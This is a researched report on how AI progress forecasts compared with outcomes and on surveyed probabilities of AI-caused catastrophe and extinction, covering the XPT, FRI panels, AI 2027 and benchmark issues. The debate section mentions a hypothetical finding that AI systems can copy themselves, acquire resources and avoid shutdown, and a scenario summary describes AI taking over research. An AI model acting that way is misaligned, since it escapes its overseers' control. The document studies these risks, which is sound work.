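Early rockets show how much experience with a similar system can help. Of the first five launches of each system Benjamin and colleagues examined, 28 percent failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches up to 1999. They estimate that the initial risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, was about ten times the risk from known dangers alone. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta, because Delta's designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches. These ratios are rough, but they suggest that a calculated risk is least trustworthy for the first system of its kind, before engineers have had any failures to learn from.

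## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

AI forecasters learn how accurate they were much sooner than reactor engineers do, because many of their questions concern benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and developers publish new scores every few weeks. But AI systems change much faster than reactors, and no well-tested theory predicts which tasks the next system will be able to do. Most of the forecasts researchers have scored underestimated recent progress, though a few well-known ones overestimated it.

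### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to FRI, the 169 participants consisted of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, ranging from benchmark scores to the risk of human extinction. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons. FRI gave prizes for good reasoning because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

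FRI could not wait decades to reward accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Rose Hadshar describes the method in a post written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on how close those predictions came. This method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so it identifies accurate forecasters only if those opinions are roughly right. The superforecasters scored higher, but only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

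By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
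| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models produced all four outcomes, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the outcomes were instead as closely linked as the probabilities allow, that chance would be 2.3 percent, their lowest probability for any one of the four. The corresponding figures for the experts are 1 in 500 and 8.6 percent. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors, even if the four questions count as a single case. The four outcomes together were somewhere between 4 and 65 times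 as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. For the same reason, a forecast of no change also does well at predicting which countries will be at war. The no-change rule must have done very badly on the four AI questions, but the average over all 38 doesn't show this.

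Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels out errors in opposite directions, but not an error that most of the group shares, such as underestimating AI progress.

By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000.

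The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting rapid progress in their own field, as well as from knowing more about it. The early results also do not show whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust, because those views had almost no correlation with short-run accuracy.

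### Panels and surveys since 2025

FRI now regularly collects forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started with 339 experts and also surveys superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's medians therefore don't show how widely experts' opinions range.

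In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

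The panel's forecast for 2030 had come true almost at once, but the evidence is limited. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A system with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve at least five of 15 about 5 percent of the time. The question also asks for the best score by any system, so a lucky result becomes more likely as developers test more systems. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

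The panel also forecasts time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours, and the public expected 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

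The same experts gave a 50 percent chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, roughly the growth they expected in the last eight months of 2026. Their median forecasts therefore imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. Progress may slow, but there was no sign of a slowdown in the measurements up to May.

Other forecasters did better on questions about a single year. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, asking them to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

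| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
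| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of benchmark scores were much better than those of the XPT, but also easier to make. They were made one year ahead, compared with almost three years for some XPT questions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent. Based on the counts in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of respondents answered after that announcement, so they already knew about a large part of the gains.

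The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, since respondents who gave later dates were about as accurate. Someone can reasonably expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still doubt that high scores will soon change the world.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey's starting value was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8, so they would have guessed too low even from the correct starting value, which triples to only $19.2 billion. Revenue beat forecasts again in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters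 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He finds that nearly everyone but the company leaders expected too little progress, and that the leaders' predictions for the next six months mostly came true within six to 18 months. He scored informal statements as well as formal forecasts, and he chose them after a period of rapid progress, so his review is weaker evidence than the XPT, which fixed its questions in advance. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

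Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The experts on FRI's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. Even a valid proof would not strictly refute either forecast, since both allow for an early success. Todd's own forecast, which gave a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, is easier to score, and he calls it "woefully off".

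Forecasters may also have underestimated how well AI systems can forecast. In a survey published in February 2026, the superforecasters on FRI's panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark in 2028. The experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. By July, FRI was reporting that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on this benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

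"Indistinguishable" falls short of "better", and it may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems in a separate contest that summer, a gap that was far from statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. The panel's forecasts of 2030 and 2033 haven't failed yet, but they now look too late.

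Even forecasters with good records have made predictions that looked too low within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's survey, published her predictions for 2026 in mid-January. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that by early March her forecast for the 50 percent time horizon already seemed clearly too low.

### Forecasts that expected too much

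Some of the best-known forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred for most of the time that people have been checking them. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published a scenario called AI 2027, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared how fast each quantity it had predicted for 2025 actually moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. On average, events had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

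The authors used this figure to stretch the scenario's dates. Its final phase, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the phase would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This method assumes that the rest of the scenario will run late by the same proportion as its first few months.

The 65 percent is an average over categories of predictions and, like the score for Finley's tornado forecasts, depends on the method of grading. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of those concern computing power, which the authors thought deserved less weight. The time horizon was moving at 104 percent of the pace implied by the authors' model, or 66 percent of the pace implied by their published graph, which contained an error.

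Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and used 75 percent for their calculations. The increase came partly from a change to the list of predictions. They say they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of the areas where the scenario had clearly been too fast. It had expected 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the best real score was 74.5. They still recorded some misses, including that public concern about AI had grown much less than they had predicted and that China had probably not merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

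*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that the AI 2027 scenario was too slow on one central measure, how much AI progress has sped up. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

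This is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and the low end might not put the speedup ahead of the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind the estimate, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue the opposite. He reports that the tasks AI systems complete reliably in real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's tests suggest. He also finds that the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Both METR and Naam could be right, because METR estimated how fast AI systems are improving, while Naam measured how much messy work they can finish.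 But forecasting when AI will replace researchers requires both measurements, and they currently imply different dates.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later over 2025. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. The group may be responding slowly to news, as economists do in their growth forecasts, but three revisions in a row would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

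Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later between 2025 and 2026, and it was August 2028 in the site's July 2026 question list. The question is still open, so their forecasts can't be scored yet, but the change means they came to see their earlier dates as too soon.

People who expect fast progress do not necessarily forecast badly. Three members of the AI Futures Project who published their answers to the AI Digest's survey finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, although colleagues who did worse may have chosen not to publish theirs. All three did worst on a question where they overestimated progress. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly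 wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

### When steady progress looks like a jump

A benchmark score can leap even when the ability behind it grows at a constant rate. Suppose a system has ability a, and the typical problem on a test has difficulty d. A common model of test results, the logistic curve, gives the share of problems solved as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat when the system is much too weak for the test, steep when ability and difficulty are about equal, and flat again near full marks. In the table, ability rises by the same amount at every step.

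| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4 points |

Judged by the scores alone, progress seems slow, then explosive, then slow again. Converting the scores into log odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), gives back the first column, which forms a straight line.

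Todd says he overlooked this in his early forecasts. At the bottom of the curve, steady progress multiplies the score instead of adding to it, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. FRI's panel may have made the same mistake with LiveCodeBench Pro. When the panel made its forecasts, the best systems had each solved one of the 15 hard problems, or 7 percent. The median forecasts were 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for 2030, a nearly straight line that rises about five to seven points a year. The rise from 7 percent to GPT-5.2's 33 percent was about one step in the table.

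ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can all solve, is a more dramatic case. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, when the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in early September, according to the foundation's posts. In log odds, these scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a gain of about 1.1 a month and then about 1.0 a month. The scores are therefore consistent with steady progress over the whole period, even though the rise looks like a sudden breakthrough.

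The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale with no maximum, also shows no jump in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with an estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. METR did estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but Mowshowitz explains that this estimate relies partly on unreleased models and that the acceleration is less clear in public models alone.

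The S-curve explains the shape of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 but not its speed. Scores rise especially fast when a test's problems are about equally hard, because a system that can solve one can soon solve most others. Developers may also have trained their systems for this kind of puzzle. Three scores from different models are too few to distinguish between these explanations or to prove that progress was steady.

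Scores on FrontierMath do not fit a pattern of steady progress. The best score was 24 percent at the end of 2024, 40.7 percent a year later and, according to Todd, 94 percent by September 2026. In log odds, this is a gain of about 0.8 in 2025 and 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. Part of the difference may come from faults in the test, since Epoch found errors in 42 percent of the problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026. In the extreme case where none of the faulty problems could be solved, the earlier scores would have been 41 and 70 percent of the solvable problems. The gains would then be 1.2 in 2025 and 1.9 in the first nine months of 2026, so progress would still have been about twice as fast in 2026. The jump therefore probably reflects a real acceleration in AI progress in mathematics, exaggerated by errors in the test.

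Steady progress can also have sudden effects. A company cannot give a job to a system that fails at it 95 percent of the time, but it may do so when the failure rate falls to 5 percent. That drop takes only three steps in the table. Forecasters who track log odds are more likely to foresee such a change, but only once scores rise above zero. When every system fails every problem, forecasters cannot tell from the test whether success is one year away or twenty.

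Forecasters who know about the S-curve can still predict scores that are too high if they assume that it levels off at 100 percent. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey noticed that SWE-bench Verified scores had reached the steep part of the curve and predicted that they would soon be near 90 percent, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent.

### Faulty tests and unclear questions

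In its review of the survey, Epoch found this result slightly puzzling. It doubted that bad questions had kept scores at 80 percent, because earlier analyses had put the share of bad questions at 5 to 10 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. At least 59 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A system that always wrote correct code might therefore have scored about 84 percent, below the median forecast of 88 percent.

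The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores. Neither fault reflects how well a forecaster understood AI progress. A forecaster's low score on this question may mean that they overestimated AI, or only that they trusted the benchmark.

A model's score also depends on how testers run it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with different supporting software, which included features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory of the task. A forecast of 90 percent would have been much too high by the first measure and too low by the second. Results can also change after evaluators have scored the forecasts. Epoch first reported the best OSWorld score of 2025 as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the median forecaster's error. The RE-Bench result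 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch thinks that models nobody had tested on it might have done better.

Questions about real-world effects avoid some of these problems but have others. The AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. The question on persuasion went unresolved because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but when scoring the prediction she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

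Some organizers use people's opinions to settle questions about the largest milestones. FRI's panel forecasts when most of its own members will agree that human-level AI exists. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm this by 2030, and experts gave 9 percent. Such questions get a definite answer, but it depends on how the judges interpret the evidence as well as on what AI can do.

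Even a well-made test can saturate, meaning that the best systems get close to full marks. A forecast that scores will reach 97 percent in 2030 can come true years early, as Todd's forecast for FrontierMath nearly did, and the test then cannot measure how far beyond that level the systems have gone. METR's time horizons have no maximum score, but they have a similar limit because METR has few very long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend of 2019 to 2025 would have put the 50 percent horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR could therefore barely tell from its current tasks whether progress had stayed on that trend or gone far beyond it.

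## Probabilities of catastrophic harm from AI

Forecasters can check a predicted benchmark score within a few years, but they will never be able to usefully check a forecast of human extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast that gave extinction a 3 percent chance may still have been right, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Published estimates of the danger from AI range from well under 1 percent to about 50 percent, partly because people were answering different questions.

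### Which harm, and by when

Extinction is the narrowest category. In the XPT, AI-caused extinction meant that AI had reduced the world's population below 5,000.

Existential catastrophe also includes permanent disasters that leave survivors, and researchers' definitions vary. In a 2023 follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute included a collapse that kept the population under 1 million, or annual world output under $1 trillion, for at least a million years. In surveys, AI researchers estimate the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could leave billions of people alive but without control over their future.

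Definitions of lesser catastrophes vary even more. The XPT asked about events that kill at least 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's threshold, as reported in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, is more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone.

Writers often confuse human extinction with existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord as giving a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which is a broader event and a longer period.

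News coverage can also change a forecast's deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

### The main estimates

The XPT's participants gave separate probabilities of AI-caused extinction for three dates. The table shows the medians.

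| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about the near future. The superforecasters' median probability of a lesser catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2.1 percent, about half their figure for nuclear weapons. For all causes together, they gave a 9 percent chance of catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of extinction, while experts from all fields gave 20 and 6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

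The medians hide huge disagreements within each group. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the AI experts' estimates for 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, so their risk estimates might have been higher if they had known how fast it would be. A survey after the tournament seems to support this. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent.

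But the second question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. The answers of 1 and 6 percent match the medians the tournament had already recorded for extinction from any cause. The comparison is rough because the tournament's 6 percent came from experts in all fields and not everyone answered the later survey. Still, much of the apparent increase may have come from asking a broader question.

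Larger surveys of AI researchers have produced higher estimates. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question did not specify a time period. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median of 1,489 answers was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

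The median doubled while the mean hardly changed. This can happen because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 percent of respondents say 5 percent or less and the rest say 10 percent or more, the median is 5 percent. If 2 percent of respondents then move from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10 percent, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers became much more worried.

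*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold this policy preference whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

The table lists the main group estimates. All are medians except the Metaculus figure, which is a mean, and the MIT figure, for which NDTV does not specify the type of average.

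| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | about 3% |
| Follow-up study, skeptics | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Follow-up study, concerned experts | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
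| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| More than 270 experts, MIT | reported 2026 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

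The MIT figure is consistent with the superforecasters' much lower estimates of extinction. An event that kills a million people is far smaller than one that kills 800 million, and the MIT experts assumed that nobody adds safeguards. By contrast, the skeptics in the follow-up study gave a lower probability to extinction or collapse than the XPT superforecasters gave to extinction alone. One person could not consistently give both estimates, because extinction or collapse is at least as likely as extinction alone. Differences between groups of respondents can evidently affect estimates more than differences between the events.

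### A debate that changed few minds

The XPT's organizers had expected participants to agree more as they exchanged arguments. But after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

The follow-up study, in April and May 2023, tested whether a smaller, more intensive debate would work better. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. All the concerned participants were experts, while nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from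 25 to 20 percent.

The organizers picked these people because they disagreed, so the two medians show how far apart informed people can be, not what experts in general believe. It is also unclear whether the debate caused the small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said the reason was that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

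Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Their forecasts about the technology were also surprisingly similar. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. Evidence of faster AI progress would therefore not settle their disagreement.

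The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others.

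The estimates were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being: 30 percent for skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. The skeptics mostly expected the danger to come later.

The study also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce the groups' disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

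The effect is small because a forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they consider it. The skeptics gave the METR finding about a 1 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to about 1 percent. If x is their estimate without the finding, then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × x = 0.1, so x ≈ 0.09 percent.

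The finding would make them ten times as worried, but they were almost sure it would not come, and its absence would hardly change their minds.

### Question wording at small probabilities

Changing a question's format can change the answer far more than months of debate. The titotal essay quotes a test from the XPT report. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

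These are reductions by factors of 600,000 and 750,000. The test changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. Percentages bring to mind values from 1 to 99, while "1 in X" odds and the lightning example bring to mind much smaller probabilities.

The relative sizes of the answers hardly changed, however. Based on the medians, AI accounted for 40 percent of the total risk in the first format and 50 percent in the second. People may have a fairly stable view of which dangers are larger but no stable view of how large they are. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggests building on this by asking whether a risk is higher or lower than some known risk. She also notes that people tend to treat very small probabilities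 as zero in most situations but exaggerate them when asked to think about them.

Nobody has shown that experts and superforecasters react as strongly as the public. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the announcement of the results, expected a smaller effect for these groups, because many experts already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. The XPT also showed its participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent, so anchoring may also have influenced the experts' median of 3 percent.

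Modesty can also push estimates up. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 percent, because a lower number would sound overconfident. His answer is about 700 times the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000. The example shows how people can exaggerate a risk, but there is no such scientific estimate for AI, so we can't conclude from it that they have exaggerated the risk from AI.

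### Who takes part

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. About a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its December 2024 survey responded. Suppose 20 percent of researchers put the risk at 30 percent and the rest put it at 2 percent. The average across all researchers is then 7.6 percent. If 20 percent of the worried researchers respond but only 8 percent of the others do, the overall response rate is about 10 percent and the survey's average is 12.8 percent.

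The bias could also understate researchers' concern, if worried researchers were too busy or too discouraged to answer. But at least one skeptic is known to have declined. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, was among about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he refused because he thought the questions presupposed the danger.

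People who choose to attend an event about AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at one such event at Harvard University gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers on a similar question. The attendees were surveyed more than two years after the researchers, and their question was worded slightly differently, so self-selection may not account for the whole difference.

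Selection affected the XPT too. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in a comment on the Morris post, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

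Choosing only specialists in AI safety would not solve this problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the study as evidence that disagreement about the risk comes partly from differences in exposure to those ideas. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them. A one-time survey cannot tell these two effects apart.

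### Scores without outcomes

The XPT participants who scored best at predicting one another's answers gave lower estimates of extinction. AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2050 was 1.1 percent, but the median among the top-scoring fifth of these experts was 0.08 percent.

This is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates, because a forecaster who correctly believes that a risk is 20 percent and expects other informed people to agree will score badly at predicting their forecasts if they don't. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts. These believers also made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback.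 Overestimating other participants' forecasts is at most indirect evidence that these believers misjudged AI.

Short-range accuracy is a more natural test, and neither side was clearly more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views of the risks.

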